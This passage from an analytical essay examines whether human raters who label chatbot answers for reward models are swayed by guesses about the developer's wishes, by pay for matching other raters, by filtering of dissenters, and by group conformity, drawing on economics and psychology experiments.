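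In another experiment, with ten people per condition, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and told them to judge by it. This also clearly changed their labels. In a different game, people who had learned to count points kept doing so, but people who had learned to judge by regret labelled no differently from an untrained group. The researchers suspect the harder calculation had tired them. Untrained people also judged largely by regret already, so the training had less to change.

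Changing only the question had less effect. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted labels slightly towards points earned, with nine people per condition. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no reliable difference. In a follow-up game with an element of chance, neither rewording reliably produced the intended shift.

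### Following an instruction and guessing a wish

Most of these changes do not involve guessing. A rater who has been taught to count points and told to judge by them is doing the job as described. A rater who is asked a different question may give a different answer without changing her view. If a developer tells raters to prefer answers that leave decisions to the user, a rater in the funeral example who clicks A is following an instruction, and her label is little evidence of what she would have inferred without it.

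The number on the screen is closer to a hint of something the researchers wanted but didn't state. Participants could have assumed that the researchers displayed it because they wanted people to use it. But participants also knew that the vehicle was supposed to score points, so they could have used the number just to save themselves some arithmetic. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. It also gave participants a standard of success before they started, whereas a rater who compares two answers about a funeral has to decide for herself what makes one better.

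A label based on a guess about what the developer wants can be right or wrong, depending on the rater's role. A rater who stands in for the designers is supposed to work out what they would say, including in cases their guidelines missed. But if the developer wanted her own moral judgment, she shouldn't base her label on that guess. To measure how much raters guess, an experimenter has to change what they believe the developer wants while keeping the task the same.

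### Measuring the wish to please

Economists have a method for measuring how much participants change their behavior to suit the researcher. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) defines the "natural action" as what a participant would have done without any thought of the researcher. Nobody can observe this directly, so the method is to deliberately push participants in both directions and measure how far their choices move.

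The method rests on a small model of the participant. Someone choosing an action $a$, such as how much money to give away, maximises

$$U(a)=v(a)+a\,\varphi\,E[h]$$

Here $v(a)$ is what the action is worth to the participant apart from pleasing anyone. The researcher's aim, $h$, is $+1$ if a higher action would suit the researcher and $-1$ if a lower one would. $E[h]$ is the participant's belief about that aim, between $-1$ and $+1$, and $\varphi$ is how much the participant cares about the aim. The last term is zero if the participant doesn't care or thinks both aims equally likely, so a demand effect requires both a guess about the aim and a wish to act on it.

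Any study already contains cues about its purpose. Write $s$ for their strength, positive if they point towards higher actions and negative if they point towards lower ones. The researchers then add a hint of strength $t$, upwards for one randomly chosen group and downwards for another. A participant who combines the two sensibly ends up with the belief

$$E[h]=\frac{s+t}{1+st}$$

In a dictator game, a participant divides $10 with a stranger who has no say. In this invented example, people would naturally give $4.00 on average, the cues in the study point weakly towards generosity ($s=0.3$), and a full unit of belief changes the gift by a dollar. The researchers add hints of strength 0.5.

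| What participants read | Belief about the researchers' aim | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | +0.30 | $4.30 |
| A hint to give less | −0.24 | $3.76 |
| A hint to give more | +0.70 | $4.70 |

The researchers see only the last column. They correctly conclude that the natural gift is between $3.76 and $4.70. If they had relied on the $4.30 from the group without a hint, their estimate would have been slightly off.

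The conclusion assumes that people generally go along with a hint instead of defying it, and that the hint is at least as strong as the existing cues. If the hints in the example had a strength of only 0.2, the downward hint would leave belief at +0.11 and the average gift at $4.11, while the upward hint would produce an average gift of $4.47. The natural gift of $4.00 would then lie outside the range, and the researchers would have no way to tell.

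De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to eleven standard tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The tasks included dividing money, investing it, trusting a partner with it and pressing keys for ten minutes. In the weak hint, the researchers said they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong hint, they asked for more or less in a sentence that began "You will do us a favor if".

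Weak hints had little effect. Groups given opposite weak hints differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference could have been chance. With strong hints, the average difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 depending on the task. In the dictator game, people gave 17 percent less after a weak hint to give less than after a weak hint to give more. With strong hints, the gap was 42 percent.

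If 60 percent of raters naturally prefer answer A to answer B, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations between opposite hints would be about six percentage points. A hint might then move A's share to 57 or 63 percent, depending on its direction. A gap of 0.6 would be about 29 points, so a hint against A could lower its share to about 45 percent and reverse the majority. This conversion assumes that hints affect preference labels the way they affect gifts and investments, which nobody has shown.

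When de Quidt and colleagues asked participants afterwards what the researchers wanted to find, strong hints (requests) and weak hints (stated expectations) had changed their answers by similar amounts. Participants seem to have understood both kinds of hint about equally well, so knowledge of the aim doesn't explain why they acted far more on the requests. The requests may have made them surer of the aim, or made them care more about it.

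In another experiment, the same people chose first without a hint and then with a strong one that openly asked for a particular response. About 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent did not change and 5 percent moved the other way.

Real money did not consistently reduce the effect of hints. People responded to hints about as much when dividing real money as when dividing imaginary money, even though following a hint to give more costs them something only when the money is real. In the key-pressing task, strong hints had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing for their score as on people who were paid for it. The researchers estimated from this task that participants valued pleasing them about as much as a 20 percent increase in a one-cent piece rate.

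### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents and told randomly chosen groups what the researchers hoped to find. In one experiment, respondents chose between two news items labelled with their source, such as Fox News or MSNBC. Some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another version, some read the opposite prediction and a plausible reason for it.

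Telling respondents the hypothesis did not make their answers more supportive of it. The only result near statistical significance was in the opposite direction, and it did not recur in the next survey. The researchers then offered some respondents an extra 25 cents for answering in line with the hypothesis. This produced the expected change in some experiments but no detectable change on average.

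Many respondents missed the hypothesis even when it was stated outright. Without being told it, a third picked the right one from a list after the experiment. In the first surveys, stating it raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points, so at least a large minority still got it wrong. A blog post titled *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays an objection from a researcher named Sood that people may fail to please the experimenter only because they aren't reading. De Quidt and colleagues have some evidence for this from a survey panel chosen to resemble the US population. About 65 percent of the panel failed an attention test, and those who passed responded significantly more to hints.

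The surveys also could not detect a demand effect that moved both experimental groups equally, because Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between the groups. Suppose 60 percent of people choose an item from a friendly source and 50 percent choose it from a neutral one. If a hint raised these figures to 70 and 60 percent, the difference would still be ten points and the test would show no demand effect. That test suits a political scientist who wants to know whether the source matters, but a developer who trained a reward model on the answers would be using data that was off by ten points.

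Pleasing the researcher was also harder in these surveys than it would be in preference labelling. A respondent usually saw one version of the material, so to please the researcher she had to work out which answer to it would support a claim about both versions. A rater sees both responses and can simply choose the one she thinks the company wants.

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review more recent evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally prevents problems. Part of good experimental design is hiding what the researchers hope to find. For much of the rating job, however, developers want raters to know what they are looking for, so they give them guidelines and examples and correct their mistakes.

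### Where a reviewed rater fits

A rater who has worked on a project for months has had more chance than a survey respondent to learn what the researchers want. Sparrow's raters, for example, completed practice tasks and saw the researchers' answer after each, which is a much stronger cue than a sentence about what the researchers expect. The 0.13 from weak hints is therefore a poor upper limit for such a rater, for the same reason that a hint of 0.2 failed in the dictator example. She is also likely to be paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers written for a different request, their raters scored these lower than the genuine answer more than 97 percent of the time.

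A rater also has more reason than a participant in an experiment to care what the people paying her want. Reviewers can reject her work, a firm can decline to renew her contract, and some schemes tie pay directly to agreement with other raters. But people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also depend on the approval of whoever posts the work, and de Quidt and colleagues found that they responded to hints about as much as the survey panel did. Mummolo and Peterson's 25-cent bonus did not reliably produce the desired answers either. Depending on approval may not be enough to change people's answers unless they believe that approval depends on the particular answer they give. A rater who has had labels sent back has learned that some answers can be rejected, whereas a participant in a dictator game gets paid even after keeping all $10.

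A rater's wish to please may also depend on whom she is working for. De Quidt and colleagues suggest that it could differ between a firm and a researcher, but they did not test a firm. Some people would do a favour for a university but not for a technology company. Others might defer to an employer about what its product should say, as the people in Sofia deferred to clients.

On matters that the developer has taught and checked, the strong hints look like the better comparison. A rater who knows that reviewers mark down flattery will probably mark it down too, and usually she should. The funeral question is less clear, since no one may ever have corrected her on anything like it. She has to guess from what she learned in other cases, perhaps from a rule about humility or an example that ended with a counsellor's telephone number. She will be less sure of that guess than of one about flattery,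 and in the economists' model a less certain guess changes her answer less.

It also matters whether raters guess alike. Suppose that 70 percent of raters privately prefer A, and that 40 percent, whatever their own view, choose the answer they think the company wants. If all of that 40 percent think the company wants B, the share choosing A falls to 42 percent, and A's reward score minus B's falls from 0.85 to about −0.32. If half of them think it wants A and half think it wants B, 62 percent choose A and the difference is about 0.49. The reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer in the first case and only underestimates A's lead in the second, even though the same share of raters tried to please the company in both.

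None of these experiments changed what preference raters believed a developer wanted while keeping the instructions and answers the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected preference labels, but on paths through a game with a known scoring rule. The experiments on hints used tasks involving money and effort, and the surveys asked about political opinions. The missing experiment would need one extra sentence on the screen, telling some raters that the company expects more people than usual to choose A and others that it expects more to choose B. It would also need a group that saw neither sentence and said which answer they thought the company wanted, to show which way raters were already leaning.

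## Does rewarding agreement make raters report the common answer?

A rater whose pay depends on matching someone else's label has a reason to guess that label, even if she doesn't care about pleasing the company. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters partly by their agreement with its researchers, but most documented checks of this kind come from other data work, such as labelling images and offensive tweets.

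### How agreement affects pay and continued work

Some projects use gold labels to decide whose work to keep. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had people on Mechanical Turk judge whether tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter were offensive. Three linguists first labelled a pool of tweets, and the ones they all agreed on became the gold standard. Raters then received batches of five tweets, one of them gold. The researchers discarded any batch in which the rater got the gold tweet wrong, and later removed every rater who scored below 70 percent on the gold tweets.

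A rater doesn't necessarily lose money when a label is discarded, but did under one scheme in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), where image labellers earned four cents for each object they labelled in line with answers the researchers already had.

Rejected work can limit which tasks a rater can do later. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and people with too many rejections can lose access to the platform, as Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) note in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. Some tasks are also open only to people with a good record. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, required more than 100 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent, which they describe as common qualifications. At that threshold, someone with 1,000 completed tasks can have at most 49 rejections. If she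 suspects that requesters reject unusual answers, she may see giving one as a risk to her future work as well as her payment for the task.

A bonus for matching other raters requires no gold label. In the simplest version, which *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) formalizes, everyone receives a base payment, and a rater earns a bonus if her answer matches that of one randomly chosen other rater. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73 percent said a bonus would increase their effort, although some added that they would have to trust the requester to pay it. The survey question was about effort, so the result doesn't show that anyone would change an answer for a bonus.

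Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a bonus for preference raters who do well enough on gold questions. Because a choice between two texts usually has no clearly correct label, they use pairs of answers for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of pairs.

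A reward model learns from earlier preference labels, so this procedure checks new raters largely against old ones. If earlier raters leaned heavily towards the approved answer on family duties, the model could be very certain of B, and the funeral question could become a gold question with B as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which might prevent this. They also want gold questions to look like ordinary ones, so a rater has to treat every question as one that might affect her bonus.

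### What a ten-cent bonus rewards

Suppose the funeral rater prefers A but expects 70 percent of other raters to choose B, and she earns ten cents if her answer matches that of another rater picked at random. Choosing B earns her seven cents on average, and choosing A earns three. She therefore does better by choosing B unless she values giving her honest answer at more than four cents.

More generally, if the bonus is $b$ and she expects a share $p$ of the others to choose B, the difference is

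$$bp-b(1-p)=b(2p-1)$$

With a ten-cent bonus, the difference is one cent if she expects 55 percent to choose B and eight cents if she expects 90 percent. With flat pay, the difference is always zero.

The same matching bonus pays most for an honest answer if the rater thinks another rater is most likely to give that answer too. Faltings and colleagues call such a belief "self-dominant". The funeral rater's belief is not self-dominant. A matching bonus therefore discourages honesty specifically among people who think they are in the minority, including those who are wrong about this.

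A whole group can be wrong. Suppose that seventy of a hundred raters privately prefer A, that everyone expects 70 percent to choose B, and that honesty is worth less than four cents to each of them. All hundred choose B. Anyone who then switched to A alone would match nobody and lose the full ten cents. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The raters would earn just as much if they all chose A, which most of them prefer.

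Raters will not all value honesty equally, and the outcome depends on how much they differ. If the values they place on it are spread evenly between zero and five cents, 56 of the 70 switch to B at first, which brings B's share to 86 percent. Choosing A now loses a rater 7.2 cents, more than any of them values honesty, so the remaining 14 also switch if they learn B's share. If the values are spread evenly between zero and twenty cents, only 14 switch, and B's share is 44 percent. Raters who learned that would realise that A was more likely to earn the bonus. But people who label alone don't usually see each other's answers, so they would have to infer B's share from how often they earned the bonus.

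*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses such payments mathematically for two players. It proves that rewarding agreement can elicit common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. Rewarding agreement doesn't reliably elicit what only one of them knows. Someone who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" because the other player might not know the species. The funeral rater is in a similar position if she has a good reason for preferring A but doubts that other raters have thought of it.

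Waggoner and Chen also show that when nobody can check the answers, it is virtually impossible to design a payment rule that avoids equilibria in which the answers reveal nothing. If two players are asked which of two outcomes is more likely, and each tries to anticipate the other's answer, they can even both report the outcome they know to be very unlikely.

### Paying people to match in order to measure norms

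Economists sometimes use a matching bonus to elicit the answer people expect others to give. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) paid respondents to anticipate how others would rate an action and "not to reveal their own personal preferences". Their 199 subjects, recruited at or near three American universities, read about a person dividing money with a stranger and rated each possible division on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers then picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10, depending on the site, to everyone whose rating of it was the most common in the session.

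Krupka and Weber wanted, in part, to see whether ratings would differ when people reached the same division in different ways. In one version, the person starts with $10 and can give some away. In the other, both people start with $5, and the first can give money to the second or take money from them. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1.

| What the deciding person ends up with | Average rating when giving from $10 | Average rating when both start with $5 |
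|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking money less acceptable than failing to give it, even when both led to the same final split. From these ratings, Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would choose an equal split when they could take money than when they could only give it. They tested this with 106 other people, who made the decision anonymously with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 37 percent chose the equal split when they could take money and 17 percent when they could only give it. From these choices, they estimated that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

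The ratings therefore helped to predict what other people did. But Krupka and Weber's experiment only partly supports the idea that any matching bonus turns a question about one's own view into a measurement of norms. They asked what was socially appropriate and told respondents that the goal was to match, whereas a preference rater is usually asked which answer is better. All of their respondents had the matching bonus, so we can't tell how differently people would have answered for flat pay. Many may have privately thought that taking was worse than not giving, and their own views would then have produced much the same table.

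*Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that the method gave similar results whether respondents were dividing the money, receiving it or uninvolved. This suggests that respondents set aside their own financial interests, but they may still have relied on their moral views, which could be the same in all three roles.

The method also depends on respondents having a shared idea of what others will say. Krupka and Weber's respondents mostly agreed about selfish divisions of $10, but 43 percent rated giving it all away very appropriate and 26 percent rated it very inappropriate. If raters have no clear expectation of what others will say about funerals, a bonus for agreement does little to guide their answers.

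Whom raters expect to match also matters. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked subjects rating tipping and punctuality to match either a random participant from their university or one defined by birthplace. A data project that pays raters to match each other would, at best, measure what raters expect from other raters. If most raters are young graduates, their expectations may differ from the public's.

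### What people do when matching pays

Gao and colleagues tested whether people would lie for a reward that depended on others' answers. They recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk for a game about Halloween. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and told a clown which kind it was. The reward depended on the player's own claim and the other players' claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of each other's earlier claims.

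The researchers designed the payments so that players would do best by telling the truth if they expected everyone else to. But players could also all claim the same candy, regardless of which one they got. Under one rule that Gao and colleagues describe, everyone telling the truth would earn an average of $0.91 per round, while everyone claiming the same candy would earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on which candy they chose. When claiming the same candy paid more than telling the truth, most players learned to do it. Other payment rules that made this unprofitable or impossible stopped it but did not make players truthful. When pay did not depend on other players' reports, most people consistently told the truth.

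This is good evidence that paying for agreement can make honest people stop reporting what they know, though the game made this easier than labelling would. The instructions presented a false claim as acceptable, and players could watch what others were doing. Lying about candy is also unlikely to make anyone feel guilty, so in terms of the funeral example, honesty was probably worth very little to the players.

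Faltings and colleagues used a more ordinary task: counting the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. Some people first read that images like this contained 60 devices on average, which gave them an obvious figure to expect from others. If a matching bonus pulls people towards the answer they expect from others, it should have strengthened the effect of this misleading hint.

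| Payment | Error without a hint | Error with a hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching another person to within one | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for "a reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 |

The error is the difference between the group's average count and the true count, 34. Among people given the hint, those paid to match had a smaller error than those paid a flat five cents, although that difference could have been chance, and those paid a flat one cent had a slightly smaller error still. These results therefore show no sign that paying people to match made them follow the hint. Someone who has counted about 34 devices has good reason to think that others who count will get a similar number, so her belief is probably self-dominant. A rater making a private moral judgment has less reason to think that others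 agree.

People offered the vague bonus did worst. When the hint was the correct figure of 34, their error was 9.10, compared with 2.94 for people on flat pay, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They may have been unsure what the researchers would consider reasonable, but the experiment did not investigate the cause.

Two experiments used tasks that require more interpretation. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for people analysing a website's content. According to Faltings and colleagues, schemes based on agreement worked best, and the researchers concluded that people thought about how others would respond and therefore worked more objectively. Thinking about others' responses is useful for identifying a page's content, but it could hide a rater's own view on a question such as whether one may skip a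 father's funeral.

Faltings and colleagues also describe an experiment by Harris, published in 2011, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how well a job application fitted a job description. Rewards for agreeing with a human resources expert, or penalties for disagreeing, made the ratings more accurate. But accuracy was measured against the expert's own rating, so people could equally have learned to judge applications better or to guess what an expert would say.

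None of these experiments involved a moral judgment or a preference between two chatbot answers. The candy game shows that paying people to agree can suppress honest reports, but the counting task shows that it doesn't always do so. Whether preference labelling is more like the candy game or the counting task depends on whether raters think others share their view, which will vary from question to question.

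### How filtering changes the data even if everyone is honest

Checks can shift a dataset towards the common answer without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose a hundred raters report their own views on the funeral question, seventy for A and thirty for B. The developer notices that twenty of the raters who chose B often disagree with the majority on family matters, assumes they are poor workers and removes their labels. A's share rises from 70 to 87.5 percent, and the difference between the two answers' reward scores rises from 0.85 to 1.95.

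Keeping only the majority label for each question also removes dissent. For *Dialguide*, a dataset for controlling chatbots, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected three judgments on whether a guideline was relevant to a conversation and kept the majority label. That is reasonable for judging relevance. But if 70 percent of raters favour A on a moral question, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will favour A about 78 percent of the time. The minority's share of the labels then falls from 30 percent to about 22 percent, even though nobody removed a rater.

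A more sophisticated approach keeps every rater but gives some more weight. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard model in 1979 to combine doctors' conflicting records about the same patients. It assumes that each item has one true but unknown answer and that each rater has her own error rates. A computer starts with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority label, and estimates how often each rater disagrees with these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

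In a simple version with two possible answers, where a rater is right with probability $q$ whichever answer is true, her label has the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A rater with an estimated accuracy of 90 percent has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60 percent has 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second. This weighting makes sense when doctors record a patient's condition, but on moral questions the model can assign raters a high error rate just because they hold a minority view. It also usually assumes that raters make errors independently, so if many of them click the answer they expect others to click, it is likely to treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

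If raters answered honestly and the developer dropped those who disagreed, anyone who still has the original labels can restore the missing ones. Restoring labels won't help if raters changed their answers to earn a bonus or avoid a rejection. A developer could test for this by paying some randomly chosen raters a flat rate and, before removing anyone, comparing their labels with those of raters paid for agreeing with others.

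### Careless raters and honest dissenters

Developers have a good reason for these checks, because some people answer quickly without reading and their labels carry no information about anyone's view. If a fifth of raters clicked at random on the funeral question and the rest reported their own views, A's share would fall from 70 to 66 percent, and the difference in reward scores would fall from 0.85 to 0.66. In these examples, random clicking distorts the scores less than removing twenty honest dissenters did.

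Gold questions can detect careless work on preference labels. Liu and colleagues tested theirs with 90 raters on Prolific. Raters who got every gold question right scored higher on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger than with a more familiar check, a question that instructs raters to select a particular option. But a higher score on preference labels means closer agreement with the dataset's existing labels, so a careful rater with unusual opinions could also score badly.

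A matching bonus is less useful against someone who doesn't read. If the bonus is ten cents for matching another rater and 70 percent of raters choose the more dutiful answer, a person who clicks at random earns five cents per question on average, and one who always picks the dutiful-sounding answer earns seven. In the ESP Game, two strangers scored points for typing the same word about a picture. Players used a similar shortcut by typing very common words, so the designers made those words "taboo" and stopped awarding points for them. Other payment rules give a larger bonus for matching on a less common answer.

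How much gold labels discourage dissent depends on which questions have them. Leonardelli and colleagues used only tweets on which their three experts agreed as gold questions, and the remaining raters still often disagreed after the unreliable ones were removed. All five raters agreed on about 43 percent of the tweets, four of five on 29 percent, and three of five on 28 percent. The researchers read the tweets that split raters three to two, and most of the disagreement seemed to come from genuine differences in interpretation.

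A developer who wants private moral judgments could keep moral questions out of the gold set altogether. A pair in which one answer replies to a completely different request would catch raters who aren't reading, without showing them which view of funerals is rewarded.

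## Do raters' moral judgments move towards other people's?

A rater who earns nothing for agreeing may still change her answer when she learns what other people think. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, first with judgments of line length and later with moral dilemmas. Most of their subjects were students or online volunteers who sat with a group or saw its answers on a screen. Most raters label alone, so the experiments apply mainly to situations where raters learn each other's opinions, such as training sessions and meetings about disputed labels.

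### From line lengths to moral dilemmas

Solomon Asch asked 123 young men which of three lines matched a fourth, after several accomplices had all chosen a wrong one. The men gave the same wrong answer in 36.8 percent of such trials. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 similar studies from 17 countries. They found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people more readily put a group's goals ahead of their own. This difference could matter because companies hire raters in many countries. But Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, describe an experiment that found no difference between samples from China, Korea and the United States.

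People follow a group on matters of opinion at least as readily as when judging the lengths of lines. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, or 25 percent when they paid participants for correct answers. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the conformity rate was 38 percent.

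Paying for correct answers does not always reduce conformity. In an experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people did eyewitness tasks after two accomplices had given wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because someone who can't work out the answer has good reason to treat the group's answer as evidence. A bonus for "accuracy" on a contested moral question might therefore make raters rely more on each other's answers.

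Kundu and Cummins applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas in 2013. Their subjects judged whether actions were permissible, either alone or after accomplices had answered. Capuano and Chekroun report a strong effect, but only 33 students took part, so its size is uncertain.

Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a larger version on Zoom with 120 adults. Some answered eight dilemmas alone, and others answered after four accomplices on the same call had all given the answer that most people reject. One dilemma asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Nobody who answered alone said yes, but 15 percent did after the accomplices had said yes. Answers shifted towards the accomplices on all eight dilemmas, by an average of about 14 percentage points, though on four of them the difference could have been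 chance.

A shift of that size would matter in preference data. If the share of raters who favour answer A to the funeral question fell from 70 to 56 percent, the difference between the two answers' reward scores would fall from 0.85 to 0.24. But raters seldom have to answer aloud, on camera, after four people who all disagree with them.

### Majorities on a screen

Raters are more likely to see figures for other people's answers than to face a group in person. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017), subjects judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and some saw invented figures for how earlier participants had answered. In both of the paper's studies, subjects conformed strongly to a majority that refused the sacrifice but hardly at all to one that accepted it. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people would rather appear to stick to principles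 than to decide by outcomes.

If raters behave the same way, their mistakes about public opinion won't cancel out. Suppose that 400 raters judge the funeral question, and half privately prefer A while half prefer B, the dutiful answer. In each group, half think the majority favours A and half think it favours B. If 20 percent of those who prefer A switch when they think the majority favours B, but only 5 percent of those who prefer B switch when they think the majority favours A, then 20 raters switch to B and 5 switch to A. B ends up with 215 of the 400 labels, although beliefs about the majority were evenly balanced.

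It isn't clear how general the asymmetry is. In the Zoom experiment, which Bostyn co-wrote, accomplices who approved of harm moved people about as much as those who opposed it. Approval of killing the healthy patient rose by 15 points, and approval of breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb fell by 16, from 78 to 62 percent. A comparison across all eight dilemmas is less reliable, because the researchers classified some answers oddly. For example, one dilemma asks whether you may stop a colleague from ending a patient's life support to take his organs, and they counted "no" as the principled answer.

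Simply seeing how many others condemned or accepted an act can change how people judge it. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, 592 people read about either a family that eats its dead dog or lifeboat passengers who sacrifice an injured man. They rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Before rating it, some read that about sixty earlier participants had condemned the act, while others read that about sixty had found it acceptable. The two groups' ratings differed by about 1.3 points for each story, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings from people who saw no count fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group's.

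These participants resembled raters more closely than Asch's did, since they worked alone at a screen for small payments and never met the people whose opinions they read. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory also found that people who rated moral decisions online tended to move towards ratings they saw from others. However, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lisciandra and others in which subjects conformed when they answered aloud among accomplices, but not when they read the accomplices' answers and replied on a computer.

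### Measuring the same person twice

Most of these experiments compared different people, so they can't show whether anyone gave up a view they already held. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) measured students' opinions before, during and after contact with a group. They analysed answers from 163 students who had said in advance that they opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. In the laboratory, each student joined what looked like an online group that would soon meet to discuss the subject. A computer simulated the other members, who gave their opinions first, and either all of them or all but one supported torture.

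On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the students' average moved from −2.28 to −0.20. Eighty percent expressed less opposition than before, 17 percent did not change and 2 percent expressed more. Each student then clicked a button that seemed to disconnect her from the group, and answered again in private. The private average was −0.23, so almost all of the change remained.

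That looks like a real change of mind, but there are two other possible explanations. Students answered the private question moments after the public one, and a student who had just told a group that she was undecided may have wanted to stay consistent. Also, because the researchers had selected people who opposed torture, some would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. The experiment had no comparison group that saw no opinions, so it couldn't check for this, though the effect is unlikely to account for a drop of two points.

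Students who saw their opposition to torture as a matter of core moral values resisted the group more, even when Aramovich and colleagues controlled for the students' certainty and how important they found the issue. The correlation was modest, at about 0.2. Having one other group member who opposed torture increased resistance about as much. The funeral rater has a fairly clear preference, but she may not regard it as a core moral value.

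Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, also measured private views first. 103 Polish students read 20 short descriptions of questionable behaviour at home, such as a woman getting a job because her father knows the boss, and judged whether each person was mainly good or bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people aloud, after three accomplices who always contradicted the students' earlier answers. The students changed 43 percent of their judgments.

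Some of those judgments would have changed without any accomplices. Bocian and colleagues, who had no control group, cite correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between moral judgments made roughly a week apart. If good-or-bad judgments are that stable and opinion is evenly divided, between 15 and 20 percent of answers will change without any group influence. Every such change would count as conformity here, because the accomplices always took the opposite side. The group's influence might then be closer to 25 percentage points than to 43. That would still be a large effect, although the researchers deliberately chose behaviour that people find hard to judge.

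Students changed their minds less when the behaviour hurt someone (32 percent of the time) than when it involved disloyalty (48 percent) or unfairness (52 percent). The funeral question concerns loyalty and family duty more than injury, so judgments about it may also change more easily.

### Where raters hear other opinions

Raters often hear from someone senior, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat channels or the alignment meetings at the firm in Sofia. The senior person may just be explaining company policy. But if a reviewer says only "I'd have gone with B", the rater can't tell whether that is a rule or a personal opinion.

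Raters for Google have also had to settle disagreements with each other. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former employees of the contractor GlobalLogic for the *Guardian* article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. One said she compared two chatbot responses and chose the one that fitted the guidelines better. Other raters then judged the same responses, and those who disagreed met to reach a consensus. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Some of her prompts raised moral questions, such as when corruption is good.

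This is one worker's account, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told the *Guardian* that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models, so Google may not have used them to train a reward model. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal quotes, finds the account plausible in general terms, saying that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation tend to sway a group's decision.

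The effect of such meetings on a dataset depends on which side wins when raters disagree. Suppose that 70 percent of raters prefer A and that two randomly chosen raters judge the funeral question. Both choose A 49 percent of the time, both choose B 9 percent, and they disagree 42 percent. If each side wins half of the disputes, A still gets 70 percent of the final labels. If B's supporters win two-thirds of them, perhaps because they feel surer of public approval, A's share falls to 63 percent and the difference in reward scores drops from 0.85 to 0.53.

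Either way, the final labels agree perfectly. A developer who keeps only those labels won't know that the raters disagreed in 42 percent of cases, and may mistake two identical labels for independent judgments. Saving each rater's first answer would avoid both problems with almost no extra work.

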